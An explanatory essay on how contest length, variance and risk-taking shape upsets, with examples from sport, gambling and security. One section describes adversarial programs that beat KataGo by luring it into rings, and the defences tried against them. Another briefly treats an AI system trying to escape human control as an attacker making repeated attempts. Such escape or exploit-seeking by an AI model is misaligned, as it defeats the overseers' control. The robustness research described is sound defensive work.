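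The change did not produce more upsets over whole maps. The lower-ranked team won 41.7% of maps under the old rules and 40.8% under the new ones in the same ten months. The new rules arrived with a new version of the game, which changed the weapons, movement and economy. Teams that started on the defending side won about one extra round per half before the change, but had no such advantage afterwards. Only three of the 43 weeks around the switch included matches under both sets of rules, too few to separate the effects of these changes. The estimate of the correlation is therefore much firmer than any conclusion about how the shorter format affected upsets.

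With a correlation of 0.074 between rounds, a half, however long, can provide no more information about which team is better than about 13.5 independent rounds. This limit assumes that the fiftieth round is as closely linked to the first as the second is, which Parshakov warns his data cannot test. If the link weakens as rounds get further apart, there may be no limit. Either way, he expects extra maps to identify the better team more efficiently than longer halves.

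Parshakov attributes the correlation to the money that teams carry from round to round. Ratings that miss part of a team's real strength would also produce more one-sided halves than expected, and the scores alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### Uncertainty about who is stronger

Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that side A is stronger and a 20% chance that side B is. The stronger side has a 55% chance of winning each event, independently of the others. In a long contest the stronger side almost always wins, so A's chance of winning is about 80%, the same as its chance of being stronger.

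| Events | A wins | If A wins, chance that A is stronger | If B wins, chance that B is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 83% | 23% |
| 11 | 58% | 87% | 30% |
| 101 | 71% | 96% | 57% |
| 1,001 | 80% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

The last two columns show what the forecaster learns from the result. If B wins a single event, A is still probably stronger, but if B wins a contest of 1,001 events, the forecaster can be almost sure that the original belief was wrong. More events therefore give better evidence of who is stronger, but they cannot correct a mistaken forecast before the contest starts.

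The events are linked from this forecaster's point of view, even though no result affects the next. If A wins the first event, A is a little more likely to be the stronger side, so its estimated chance of winning the second rises from 53.0% to 53.3%. Playing on different days helped the team with good and bad days, but it would not help here because the same side is stronger every day.

Uncertainty about the size of the edge matters much less than uncertainty about which side has it. Suppose the forecaster is certain that A is stronger but thinks it equally likely that A wins 51% or 59% of events. A's chance of winning the contest is then about 87% with 1,001 events and 99% with 10,001, and it keeps rising towards 100% as the number of events grows.

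### When early wins make later wins easier

In many contests the winner of one event becomes stronger for the next. A simple model of this is a Pólya urn that starts with five red balls and four blue ones. For each event, someone draws a ball at random, and its colour wins. The ball then goes back into the urn with one more of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to win the next event.

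Red wins the first event 55.6% of the time. Its chance of winning the first two is 5/9 × 6/10, or 33.3%, compared with 30.9% if the events were independent. The correlation between any two events is exactly 0.1, so the effective number of events never exceeds 10. As the number of events grows, red's chance of winning more of them than blue approaches only 64%.

The first few draws have a large and lasting effect.

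| Results so far | Balls in the urn | Red's chance of winning a very long contest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 red, 4 blue | 64% |
| Red wins the first | 6 red, 4 blue | 75% |
| Blue wins the first | 5 red, 5 blue | 50% |
| Red wins the first three | 8 red, 4 blue | 89% |
| Blue wins the first three | 5 red, 7 blue | 27% |

A single loss removes red's advantage, and three losses in a row make it a clear underdog. If each drawn ball went back without an extra one, red could lose the first three of 1,001 events and still win the contest more than 99.9% of the time.

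The urn model gives exactly the same pattern of results as a model in which each side's chance varies from day to day but stays fixed within a day. We therefore cannot tell from scores alone whether a contest was one-sided because early successes raised the chance of later ones or because one side was much stronger that day. An experiment could separate these explanations by changing an early result and observing whether the later odds changed.

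A contest snowballs faster when the reward for winning each event is larger relative to what the sides have at the start. In the urn, the maximum effective number of independent events is 1 plus the starting number of balls divided by the number added after each draw. If the urn starts with nine balls and the winner of each draw gains nine instead of one, even an endless contest counts as only two independent events. If it starts with 50 red and 40 blue balls and the winner gains one, the maximum is 91, and red wins a very long contest about 86% of the time.

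A side that starts far behind rarely wins, even with snowballing. If eight of the nine original balls are red, red wins a very long contest 99.6% of the time, because it usually wins the early events too. Snowballing matters most between nearly equal sides, where the early results depend mainly on luck.

### When the weaker side finds an exploit

The edge can also change because one side learns. Suppose the weaker player wins 40% of games at first, but after ten games discovers a flaw in the opponent's play and wins 80% from then on. The opponent never corrects the flaw.

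| Games in the match | Weaker player wins the match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 9 | 27% |
| 15 | 61% |
| 21 | 87% |
| 51 | over 99.9% |

A longer match favours the stronger player as usual up to the tenth game, but every game after that helps the player who has found the flaw.

The best-known real example comes from Go, in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program specifically to beat KataGo. The second program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and had access to its network's evaluation of any position. Its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

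The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker won less often when KataGo searched more, but it still won 82% of 50 games against a million steps per move and 72% of 50 games against ten million, which take over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. A player who wins 72% of games wins a best-of-seven match about 90% of the time.

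The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. The attacker is otherwise so weak that it loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. A single rating for each player cannot represent this cycle, so a rating gap can be a very poor guide to the result of a particular match.

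An expert Go player on the research team learned the method from the attacker's games. Without computer help, they won more than 90% of their games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. They also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

The attacking program learned before the match, so its failed experiments did not count as losses in the match. Having a copy of the opponent to train against was important. When Wang and colleagues tested the same attacker against two other strong programs that it had not trained against, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. Those rates are still surprisingly high for such a weak player, but a longer match would favour the other programs.

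### Attempts to defend KataGo

Defenders can learn too. Wang and colleagues first found a different attack, which tricked KataGo into ending the game too early when it played without search. A simple rule stopped that attack completely. They then trained against the protected version and found the ring attack.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against an updated network that used only 32 steps of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 steps.

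In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which is good at recognising local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board more directly. They trained new attackers against each defence.

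| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo network, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo network, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks use some form of ring. KataGo's developer points this out for two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with 512 steps of search, but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

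A defence only has to keep the attacker below half of the games for a long match to favour the defender again. An attacker that wins 42% of games wins a 101-game match only about 5% of the time. The defender keeps this advantage only while the attacker stays the same, and in these experiments further training often restored the attacker's success. The separately trained attacker in the table took less than 5% as much computing to train as the defender it beat.

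Defending against a known attack is much easier than preventing new ones. During the nine rounds, each defender soon learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time at moderate levels of search. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that kept learning during play might be harder to exploit. KataGo could not do this in any of the tests, so the results apply to matches in which only one side can adapt.

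A network that combines KataGo's usual design with transformer layers has since resisted the attack somewhat better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested one on 24 games played by the original ring attacker. The measured probability that the attack would succeed fell from 70% with a conventional network to 24% with the combined one. Both were small networks that Ju and colleagues had trained on human games. The test used an existing attack, and earlier defences had also learned to resist attacks of that kind.

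There is some evidence of the same problem outside Go. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), programs for a competitive card game were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. Each figure comes from one training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, an even record between two players may be a poor guide to how either would do against an opponent that has studied its play.

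*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses the standard measure of this weakness, exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would win on average than it would against perfect play. A player who follows a Nash equilibrium strategy in a two-player game with opposed interests has zero exploitability, so an opponent gains nothing by studying that player, however long the match. But the player may miss chances to profit from a weak opponent's mistakes. Nobody can compute such a strategy for Go, because the game has too many possible positions.

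## What should the weaker side do, and what should the stronger?

Real competitors can often choose how much luck is involved, which neither side could do in most of the contests so far. A basketball team can shoot from further out, a hockey coach can replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker, and a gambler can choose the size of each bet. An underdog usually gains from choices that raise the variance of the result, and a favourite from choices that lower it, as long as they don't worsen the side's average result too much.

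### Two overlapping scores

Suppose a basketball favourite averages 105 points and the underdog averages 95, and each team's score has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. The bell curves of their possible scores overlap, so the underdog can win, but it usually needs to play well on a day when the favourite plays badly.

The variances of the two scores add, so the margin between them has a standard deviation of about 12 points. The underdog loses by 10 points on average, or 0.83 standard deviations, so it wins about 20% of the time if the margin is normally distributed.

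The underdog could choose a riskier plan that lowers its average margin by a point but raises the standard deviation of the margin to 16. It could also slow the game so that each team has half as many possessions, or turns with the ball. That halves the underdog's expected margin of defeat but reduces the standard deviation only by a factor of √2.

| Underdog's plan | Expected loss | Standard deviation of margin | Ratio | Underdog wins |
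|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual play | 10 | 12 | 0.83 | 20% |
| Riskier play | 11 | 16 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Usual play, half the possessions | 5 | 8.5 | 0.59 | 28% |
| Riskier play, half the possessions | 5.5 | 11.3 | 0.49 | 31% |

The riskier plan raises the chance of losing by more than 20 points from 20% to 29%, but this doesn't matter to a team that cares only about winning.

Extra variance helps the underdog in the same way as a shorter contest. If the riskier plan did not worsen the underdog's average result, it would help as much as playing only 56% of the possessions.

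The favourite should instead try to make the result less variable. If it could reduce the standard deviation from 12 to 10 by giving up one point of its expected lead, its chance of winning would rise from 80% to 82%.

### How much average score is extra variance worth?

Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, gives a general rule for these choices. For each plan, a team calculates the following ratio and chooses the plan with the highest value:

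Z = (team's average score − opponent's average score) / √(team's variance + opponent's variance)

An underdog's Z is negative, so the underdog can raise it either by narrowing the gap in average scores or by increasing the variance. A riskier strategy leaves Z unchanged if it increases the expected loss in the same proportion as the standard deviation. In the example above, raising the standard deviation from 12 to 16 is worthwhile as long as the expected loss stays below 13.3 points. A team that expects to lose by only one point should give up no more than a third of a point for the same increase.

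The average and variance of a team's score depend on the plays it chooses. If a play is worth v points and succeeds with chance p, then N independent attempts produce vNp points on average, with a variance of v²Np(1 − p). In basketball, an ordinary shot is worth two points and a long-range shot three. A team that makes half of its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots averages one point per shot with either, but threes have twice the variance. Such a team should shoot threes as an underdog and twos as a favourite.

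The riskier shot usually also lowers a team's average score. In Skinner's next example, the underdog makes 50% of its twos but only 30% of its threes, and its opponent shoots only twos and makes 55% of them. Switching to threes lowers the underdog's average score by 10% and raises its variance by about 90%. Under the rule, the underdog should switch only if it is behind by more than 0.39 points for each possession it has left, which is about eight points with 20 possessions to go.

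This team should not shoot threes from the start, even though it is the underdog. Over 100 possessions, it would win about 24% of games with twos and only 12% with threes. By the square-root law, the loss in average score grows faster than the extra spread as a game gets longer, so a risk that lowers the average score makes most sense when few events remain. Even then, the gain may be small. If the team is 12 points behind with 20 possessions left, switching to threes raises its chance of winning from about 1.3% to 1.8%.

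In Skinner's American football example, a team can choose a run that gains three yards 90% of the time, a short pass that gains ten yards 25% of the time, or a very long pass that gains 50 yards 2% of the time. The run has the best average, at 2.7 yards. With ten plays left, the team should run if it needs less than 28 yards, throw short passes if it needs between 28 and 49, and try the long pass if it needs more. Ten runs gain 27 yards on average, so the team should abandon the run almost as soon as it needs more than that. The boundary for the long pass is less exact, because the normal curve is a poor approximation when a single success decides the result.

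### Slowing the game and giving away free throws

An NBA team must shoot within 24 seconds of getting the ball. Skinner considers an underdog that makes 50% of its shots against an opponent that makes 55%. Both normally take 16 seconds per possession. If the underdog uses all 24 seconds, each team has 72 possessions in a 48-minute game instead of 90. By his rule, this raises the underdog's chance of winning from about 25% to 27%. If the underdog is no more than four points behind at half-time, it should still play slowly.

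Slowing down helps the weaker team only if it doesn't make the team shoot worse. If its success rate fell from 50% to below 49.4%, it would do better at normal speed. The favourite could cancel the delay by shooting after eight seconds instead of 16, provided it didn't miss more often.

Slow play was much more effective before 1954, when the NBA introduced the 24-second shot clock. In November 1950, the Fort Wayne Pistons held the ball for long periods against the reigning champions, the Minneapolis Lakers, and won 19–18.

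The favourite can reduce variance by fouling on purpose, a tactic known as "Hack-a-Shaq" after Shaquille O'Neal, who was poor at free throws. A foul gives the opponent two free throws worth one point each. The two free throws together have half the variance of one two-point shot with the same chance of success. In Skinner's example, the opponent makes 50% of its ordinary shots and 55% of its free throws, so each foul gives it an extra 0.1 points on average. The favourite should still foul if it leads by seven points with ten possessions left for each team, although it would win more than 95% of such games anyway.

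If tennis points are independent, the best serve is the one that wins the most points, whoever the opponent is. This conflicts with Skinner's suggestion that an underdog should consider a more aggressive second serve. Every tennis point counts the same, so a player cannot accept a lower chance of winning one in exchange for a larger reward. Chess allows that trade, because fewer draws make a match less predictable even if the expected score stays the same.

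### How the favourite can respond

The favourite can steady its own play, but that does not remove the variance the underdog has added. In the first example, the riskier plan raises the standard deviation of the underdog's score from 8.5 to 13.6. Even if the favourite scored exactly 105 points in every game, the underdog would win about 21% of the time.

A better response is to make the risky plan less productive. If a basketball team shoots only threes, defenders can crowd the three-point line. Skinner describes this with a "skill curve", which relates a play's success rate to how often a team uses it. In his example, a team makes nearly 50% of its threes if it rarely tries them and only 10% if it tries nothing else. It makes half of its twos however often it shoots them. The team scores most on average when it takes about 21% of its shots from three-point range. It should raise that share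 when it is far behind with little time left, although each increase lowers its average score further.

Each team's best plan therefore depends on the other's. Skinner and Goldman suggest in *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) that a team can usually predict an opponent's plan from the opponent's past games. They add that nobody has rigorously studied how well this works or how a clever opponent could exploit it.

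### Bold play and timid play

A gambler can raise the variance by making fewer and larger bets. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who wants to reach a target by making even-money bets, each with the same chance of winning, below one half. They proved that no strategy gives a higher chance of success than bold play, in which the gambler always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less (Schweinsberg, 2018, *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*).

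Suppose the gambler wins 45% of bets and wants to reach 100 dollars. Starting with 25 dollars, bold play means staking all 25 and then, after a win, all 50. The gambler must win both bets, so the chance of reaching 100 is 0.45², or about 20%. With one-dollar bets, that chance would be less than one in three million. A gambler who starts with 75 dollars should stake only 25, because winning 25 is enough to reach 100. If that bet loses, the gambler stakes the remaining 50. The overall chance of success is about 70%.

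As at roulette, the average loss is a fixed share of the total staked, here 10%, so the best strategy is the one that stakes the least on average. Starting with 25 dollars, bold play stakes an average of 47.50 dollars and loses an average of 4.75 dollars, leaving 20.25 dollars. Since the gambler finishes with either 100 dollars or nothing, the chance of success is 20.25%. The hard part of the theorem is proving that no strategy stakes less on average.

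If the gambler has the edge, each dollar staked earns money on average, so the gambler does best by staking as much as possible in total across all bets. Schweinsberg credits Sheldon Ross with proving that always making the smallest allowed bet is optimal in this case. A gambler who wins 55% of bets and starts with 25 dollars reaches 100 dollars 30% of the time with bold play and 99.3% of the time with one-dollar bets.

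The stronger side can be nearly certain of success without making the smallest possible bets. In *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011) consider a gambler who wins 60% of bets and wants to turn 100 dollars into 200. A single bet of 100 dollars succeeds 60% of the time. One-dollar bets are almost certain to succeed but take an average of 500 rounds. If the gambler stakes about a tenth of their current money each time, the chance of success is 99.99% and the average is 45 rounds.

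The same advice can hold when both sides choose their stakes. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* analyses two such games and finds that, in each, bold play by the weaker player and timid play by the stronger one form a Nash equilibrium, so neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

Bold play is not always the best strategy if the casino limits the size of bets. Suppose the limit is 30 dollars, the target is 100 and the gambler has 49. If the gambler bets the full 30 and loses, 19 dollars are left, and three wins in a row raise this only to 38, 68 and 98. If the first bet is 29 instead, a loss leaves 20 dollars, and three wins raise this to 40, 70 and 100. When the chance of winning each bet is small enough, a first bet of 29 is better than one of 30.

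Dubins also showed that bold play may not be best if the chance of winning depends on how much money the gambler has. The theorem is therefore only a loose guide to contests such as coups, where a larger attempt usually has different odds from a smaller one.

### When should a hockey team remove its goalkeeper?

*Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) uses scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season to work out when a losing team should replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker.

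| Chance of a goal in ten seconds | Goalkeeper stays | Goalkeeper off |
|---|---|---|
| Losing team scores | 0.65% | 1.18% |
| Leading team scores | 0.65% | 2.58% |

A losing team that removes its goalkeeper concedes more than twice as many goals as it scores, but the variance of the goal difference nearly triples. When the team trails by one goal with a minute left, removing the goalkeeper raises its chance of equalising from about 4% to 6%. The chance of conceding first rises from 4% to 14%, but this matters little because the team would probably have lost anyway.

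Asness and Brown worked backwards from the end of the game in ten-second steps, comparing at each step whether to keep or remove the goalkeeper. They found that a team one goal behind should remove its goalkeeper with 5 minutes 40 seconds left, and a team two behind with 11 minutes 40 seconds left. iNFOnews' *NHL teams are pulling the goalie earlier* gives slightly earlier times from the paper, 6 minutes 10 seconds and 13 minutes. NHL coaches usually waited until about the last minute.

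The exact time to pull the goalie depends on scoring rates, which are uncertain. If the extra attacker were 25% less effective than the data suggest, the best time for a team one goal behind would be about two and a half minutes before the end. The attacker would have to be nearly 40% less effective to justify waiting until the last minute. Most of the earlier studies that Asness and Brown list recommend a time between one and a half and four minutes before the end, often because they assumed higher scoring rates. All of them still recommend acting earlier than coaches did. According to *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023), Beaudoin and Swartz also found in 2010 that coaches usually wait too long.

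Asness and Brown suspect that coaches wait to remove the goalkeeper because they want to protect their reputations. A coach who removes the goalkeeper with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 will face much more criticism than one who waits and loses 2–1. They did not test this explanation. They also suggest that early removal might make games less entertaining by ending the suspense.

Coaches have since become bolder. In 2005–06, 2.4% of NHL goals went into an empty net, and early in the 2024–25 season the share was 7.0%, according to Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL*. The league's *NHL GMs encouraged by lots of offense parity* reports that goalkeepers that season were off the ice for an average of 1 minute 13 seconds of the last ten minutes, which is still well short of the optimum in the model.

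### Do other teams take the right risks?

Basketball teams often take more risk when they are behind, but not always at the right time. Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann (2010), in *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, found that NBA teams that were behind shot a larger share of threes in the 2007–08 season. The extra threes improved their chance of winning only when they were far behind, and were inefficient in the great majority of cases. In Skinner's example too, threes that score fewer points on average are not worth taking when the deficit is small. Teams may also shoot threes because the defence has blocked their better options, so the link between extra threes and losing could have more than one cause.

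*Live by the Three, Die by the Three*, by Goldman and Rao, gives a more favourable account of losing teams. As the value of risk increases, a team should accept a lower success rate on threes relative to twos. In four years of NBA play, losing teams' success rates changed in this way, but leading teams' did not. A team should become less cautious as its lead shrinks, because it has less of an advantage to protect, but leading teams became more cautious and shot fewer threes. Skinner and Goldman's review describes the same mistake in players who take more risk when their team has a large lead.

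NBA teams take the wrong risk at the end of close games. *Decisions in the Basketball Endgame* (2025) examines possessions from 2010 to 2025 in which a team was tied or one point behind with at most 24 seconds left. Any basket would put that team ahead, so the third point had almost no value. From 2022 to 2025, two-point shots by players other than the team's star went in more than 40% of the time, while stars' threes went in just over 30% of the time. Stars' threes made up 16% of all shots in these possessions, nearly three times their share in 2010–13. Teams would probably gain by shooting more twos, but by less than the gap suggests, because defenders would adjust and the extra shots might be harder.

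American football coaches are often too cautious. On fourth down, a team's last attempt to gain the required yards, the safe choice is usually to kick the ball. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) compares nine seasons of these decisions with a model's recommendations. On their own side of the field, coaches almost always took less risk than recommended. On the opponent's side, about half of the coaches took more risk than recommended when their team was unlikely to win. Teams with less than a 20% chance of winning took far more risk in the last quarter than in the first three. This partly resembles the delay in hockey, although average gains matter more when much of the game remains.

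Risk-taking also varies with the stakes. According to an abstract by Böheim, Freudenthaler and Lackner in Marginal Revolution's *Gender Differences in Risk-Taking* (2016), men's professional basketball teams took more risk near the end of games when a successful gamble could win the game, while women's teams took less. The men's teams did not increase their risk when failure would put them out of the tournament. If winning is all that matters, this is a mistake, because a team that loses is eliminated however cautiously it played.

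## What if one side must win every time?

On 12 October 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's annual conference. She survived. Later that morning the IRA claimed responsibility and threatened, as quoted by The Journal, "we only have to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always".

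When one success is enough for the attacker, extra attempts help it, even against a defender who stops nearly all of them.

### A small risk, repeated

If a defender has probability d of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the probability of stopping all n attempts is dⁿ. The table compares this with majority rule for a defender who stops 99% of attempts.

| Attempts | Defender stops most of them | Defender stops all of them |
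|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.004% |

Over 100 attempts, the attacker succeeds once on average, and the chance of no success is about e^(−1), or 37%. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 100, the defender would have to stop each one with 99.9% probability. For 1,000 attempts, the chance of stopping each one must rise to 99.99%, because ten times as many attempts require a failure rate one-tenth as high.

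The IRA never killed a prime minister. If the Brighton bomb had killed Thatcher, she would have been only the second to be assassinated, after Spencer Perceval in 1812, according to McIntyre (2024). The IRA had to be "lucky once" to kill her, but one success would not necessarily have ended British rule in Northern Ireland, which was its wider aim. Its full statement, reprinted by Mac Eoin in *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*, says that Britain could not occupy the country "and get away with it". Thatcher at first slowed her talks with the Irish government because she did not want to look as if a bomb had forced her to make concessions. The two governments signed the Anglo-Irish Agreement 13 months after the bombing.

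### An attack is also a chain

Within a single attempt, the attacker is the side that must win every time, because an attack usually takes several steps and one failure can ruin it. At Brighton the bomber had to get into the hotel, hide the bomb, keep it hidden for 24 days and have it explode at the right time. All of that worked, but the explosion did not kill Thatcher.

Suppose an attempt has m steps and the attacker completes each one with chance s. If the steps are independent, the attempt succeeds with chance s^m and fails with chance 1 − s^m. All n attempts fail with chance (1 − s^m)^n, so the attacker's chance of at least one success is:

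1 − (1 − s^m)^n

If an attempt requires 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of success, one attempt succeeds about 12% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 73% of the time. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

| Case | One attempt succeeds | At least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 90%, 10 attempts | 12% | 73% |
| 5 attempts | 12% | 48% |
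| 20 attempts | 12% | 93% |
| 10 steps | 35% | 99% |
| 40 steps | 1.5% | 14% |
| 95% at each step | 36% | 99% |
| 80% at each step | 1.2% | 11% |

The chance of completing each step matters most in a long chain, because the formula raises it to the power m. In the first case, increasing that chance from 90% to 90.9% helps the attacker about as much as making nearly a quarter more attempts. The number of steps is the next most important factor. For an even chance of success, the attacker needs between five and six attempts for 20 steps, about 47 for 40 steps, and about 385 for 60.

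A defender can therefore offset a large increase in attempts by adding relatively few barriers, even weak ones. If each barrier stops only 10% of attackers, 51 barriers keep the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds below 5%. For a hundred attempts, 72 barriers are enough.

### Exposure, repairs and shared flaws

The formula assumes that the attacker can always try again under the same conditions. But a failed attempt often exposes the attacker, whether it is a terrorist cell or an AI system trying to escape human control. Suppose each failure has an even chance of ending the campaign. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and P the chance that the attacker ever succeeds. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails, avoids capture and is back at the start:

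P = p + (1 − p) × ½ × P

Suppose the side that needs only one win has a 12% chance of success on each attempt (p), and half of its failures end the campaign. Its chance of ever succeeding (P) is then only 22%, even with no limit on attempts. If one failure in ten ended the campaign, P would be 58%.

Police later arrested the man who planted the Brighton bomb, and he went to prison, according to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*. The IRA had other members and could continue without him, whereas a lone attacker's campaign would have ended with the arrest.

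Defenders can also repair the weaknesses that a failed attempt reveals. If the defender halves the attacker's chance of success after each failure, an attacker that starts at 12% has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, instead of 73%, and further attempts add almost nothing. Attackers can learn from failure too, and one that raised its success rate at each of 20 steps from 90% to 95% would triple its chance on the next attempt.

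Barriers are less effective together if they share a flaw. Three independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts let one attempt in 1,000 through. Suppose that a common flaw, such as a stolen master key, opens all three at once in 1% of attempts. Even if each barrier still stops 90% of attempts overall, about 1.1% now get past all three, roughly ten times as many. Testing each barrier separately would not reveal the difference.

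Links between attempts, by contrast, help the defender. If 12% of attackers can complete all 20 steps and the rest never can, ten attempts by the same attacker are no more likely to succeed than one. Ten unrelated attackers making one attempt each would still have a 73% chance of at least one success.

### What each side spends

So far we have assumed a fixed chance of stopping an attempt, but in practice it depends on how much each side spends. Economists call a contest "weakest link" for a side that must succeed everywhere and "best shot" for a side that needs only one success. Jack Hirshleifer introduced these terms in 1983 in a study of how people contribute to a shared good. As Kovenock and colleagues describe it, his example of a weakest link was a ring of dikes around an island, where a breach at any point can flood everyone.

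If each islander maintains one section, nobody gains by building it higher than the lowest section. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this to teams that maintain computer systems. The reliability of a weakest-link system depends on the member with the least to gain relative to the cost of effort. A larger team is more likely to include someone with very high costs, so reliability tends to fall as the team grows. If all members are identical, team size makes no difference, and each has good reason to do as much as is best for the group.

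The defender's problem is harder when the attacker also chooses how much to spend. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) study a defender who must hold n fronts against an attacker who needs to win only one. Both sides choose at the same time how much to spend on each front, and neither gets any of it back. Each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spending there, so a defender who spends three times as much as the attacker on a front holds it 75% of the time.

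Let D be the value to the defender of holding every front, and A the value to the attacker of breaking through. If D is at least (n − 1) × A, the Nash equilibrium spending on each front is:

attacker: A² × Dⁿ / (A + D)ⁿ⁺¹

defender: A × Dⁿ⁺¹ / (A + D)ⁿ⁺¹

The defender commits D/A times as much as the attacker to every front. Its chance of holding any one front is D / (A + D), and its chance of holding all n fronts is (D / (A + D))^n.

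If D is less than (n − 1) × A, the defender defends with chance D / ((n − 1) × A), spending equally on every front, and otherwise gives up and spends nothing. A partial defence would waste money, because holding all but one of the fronts is worth nothing. The defender cannot defend every time, because the attacker would then spend so much that the defence cost more than it was worth. It cannot always give up either, because the attacker would then need to spend almost nothing, and defence would become cheap.

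The table applies these formulas to a defender with a prize of 200 and an attacker with a prize of 40.

| Fronts | Chance that the defender defends | Defender's total spending if it defends | Attacker's total spending | Defender holds every front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 28 | 6 | 83% |
| 4 | 100% | 64 | 13 | 48% |
| 6 | 100% | 67 | 13 | 33% |
| 10 | 56% | 70 | 8 | 19% |
| 20 | 26% | 72 | 4 | 9% |

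With 20 fronts, the attacker puts in less effort than it would with one and wins about 91% of the time. With six or more fronts, the defender gains nothing on average from defending, because the effort cancels out the expected benefit. Clark and Konrad find that the defender's gain falls to zero with enough fronts even if defence has an advantage on each one.

The attacker can also give up. In Varian's simplest model of an attack, there is one target and the result depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. The attacker gives up if its cost of effort, relative to its prize, is higher than the defender's. The defender then does just enough to keep the attacker away.

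### One target or all of them?

In Clark and Konrad's equilibrium, the attacker needs to win only one front but spends the same amount on each, because the first units of spending on a front improve the odds there the most. If the larger force at a target always wins, and the loss of any one target is enough, the attacker instead strikes at most one target, picked at random, with a random amount of force. Kovenock and Roberson (2018) call this strategy "guerrilla warfare" in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*.

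The defender can make it pointless to attack several targets at once by protecting them all equally and varying the level of protection unpredictably. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) gives an equilibrium of this kind. Because every target has the same protection, attacking a second one takes more force without any chance of finding a weaker spot. With four targets and the prizes in the table, the attacker doesn't attack 20% of the time. If its prize rises from 40 to 80, it always attacks, and the defender gives up 37.5% of the time.

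Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions on 96 students, who played for small amounts of money. There were four targets, and the defender's prize was 200. The predicted figures below come from the equilibrium strategies.

| Who wins a target | Attacker's prize | Attacker's predicted wins | Attacker's actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in proportion to spending | 40 | 52% | 51% |
| Chance in proportion to spending | 80 | 74% | 68% |
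| Larger force always wins | 40 | 40% | 33% |
| Larger force always wins | 80 | 69% | 68% |

The theory predicted the winners fairly well, but not how attackers would behave in the first version. They should have attacked all four targets, but more than half the time they attacked one target or none. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally concentrate on one target when one success is enough. Defenders followed the predictions much more closely. In the first version, when the attacker's prize was higher, they should have protected all four targets 83% of the time and none 17% of the time, and they did so 84% and 12% of the time. Both sides spent more than the theory predicts, as people usually do in such experiments.

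### The defender's dilemma in computer security

In computer security, either side may have to win every time. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, describes the familiar defender's dilemma, in which an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise an organisation. He replies that intruders face a dilemma too, because the defender needs to detect only one sign of their presence to start a response. An intrusion that spreads to more machines leaves more signs, so someone is more likely to notice it.

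The defender's dilemma applies mainly to getting in, and the intruder's dilemma to what happens afterwards. Suppose a network has 100 possible entry points, each with a 1% chance of being open to attack. The intruder can get in 63% of the time. If it must then complete 20 steps, each with a 10% chance of detection, it reaches its goal undetected 8% of the time overall. If it needs just three steps, the figure is 46%.

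Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth* argues that people misunderstand how a typical attack works when they say hackers need to succeed only once. This criticism is fair if an intruder has many steps left after the first break-in. But Bejtlich himself accepts that in most organisations an intruder with a foothold can quickly take over the rest, which leaves the defender few chances to catch the intruder. His reply also depends on whether the defender can see the signs of an intrusion. Security teams often do not own the computers they protect, so they may be unable to monitor them properly.

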